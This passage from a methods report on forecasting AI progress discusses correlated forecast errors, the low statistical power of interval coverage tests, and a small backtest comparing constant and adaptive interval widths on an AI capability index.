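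The functions in *conformalForecast* can do much of the scoring. They calculate coverage, width and the interval score at each forecast horizon, for both a model's original intervals and conformal ones.

Overlapping forecasts tend to have correlated errors. Suppose a forecaster issues one-year forecasts every month for five years, and progress follows a random walk. Two forecasts issued k months apart share 12 − k months of shocks, so their errors have a correlation of 1 − k/12 if k is less than 12. These correlations make the average of the 60 errors about as uncertain as the average of five independent ones. An evaluation can keep all 60 forecasts, but a significance test that treats them as independent will greatly overstate the strength of the evidence.

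### How little a coverage test can detect

If forecasts are independent, the number of intervals that contain the outcome follows a binomial distribution. Suppose a test of 20 nominal 90% intervals rejects that coverage level if 15 or fewer contain the outcome. Intervals with true 90% coverage would fail this test 4.3% of the time. If true coverage is only 75%, the test detects the problem about 59% of the time.

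| Independent forecasts | Reject 90% coverage at | Chance of detecting 80% coverage | 75% coverage | 60% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 hits or fewer | 12% | 22% | 62% |
| 20 | 15 hits or fewer | 37% | 59% | 95% |
| 40 | 32 hits or fewer | 56% | 82% | Over 99% |

At two forecasts a year, collecting 40 takes 20 years. Coverage also can't show that 20 intervals are too wide, because correct 90% intervals contain all 20 outcomes 12% of the time. The contests and the survey described above provide only 11 resolved benchmark outcomes in total, for intervals at different levels from different forecasters.

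A forecaster with many series can also use the Friedman test, as Sabashvili did, to check whether some methods consistently rank above others across data sets. AI forecasters have too few independent series to use this test or to pool errors as Farmer and Lafond did.

### Constant and adaptive widths on AI data

No published study appears to compare constant and adaptive interval widths on series of AI progress, although one could easily have been missed. Pimpale and colleagues compared central forecasts but did not score intervals, and Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves was also about the trend rather than the intervals. Manokhin and Sabashvili each compared interval methods, but on other kinds of data.

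*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* measures interval coverage on AI benchmarks, but for missing scores, not future ones. It hides ten known scores on each of 23 benchmarks and predicts them from the models' other results. The conformal 80% intervals covered close to 80% of the hidden scores. Their median width fell from 32 to 23 points as the number of known scores on the benchmark rose from 5 to 20. This supports wider intervals for benchmarks with few results. The test can't show whether the width should follow recent errors, because it did not forecast future scores.

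The half-yearly ECI series is long enough to backtest only three forecasts, because the first forecast needs at least three earlier changes. Each forecast in the next table looks one step ahead and has a 90% interval, using a random walk with drift. One version estimates drift and volatility from all earlier changes, and the other uses only the last three.

| Forecast for | Actual score | From all earlier changes | From the last three changes |
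|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 147.1 | 140.2 ± 16.1 | 140.2 ± 16.1 |
| October 2025 | 150.5 | 152.4 ± 13.7 | 154.2 ± 15.7 |
| April 2026 | 161.3 | 155.4 ± 10.7 | 158.1 ± 12.6 |

Both versions' intervals contain every outcome, so their interval scores equal their widths, which average 27.0 points using all changes and 29.6 using the last three. The version that follows recent volatility does slightly worse because the Student t multiplier is larger for only three changes. This made its intervals wider even though its volatility estimates were lower for the second and third forecasts.

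This isn't a true backtest, because all the scores come from the July 2026 edition of the index. The difference is also small compared with the noise. If errors are normal and the interval is exactly right, the standard deviation of a single interval score is 83% of its average. The standard error of the mean is then 48% of the average for three independent scores and 19% for 20. Comparing two methods on the same outcomes removes some of this noise, but the gap here is only 10%, and it rests on two forecasts because the first row is the same for both methods.
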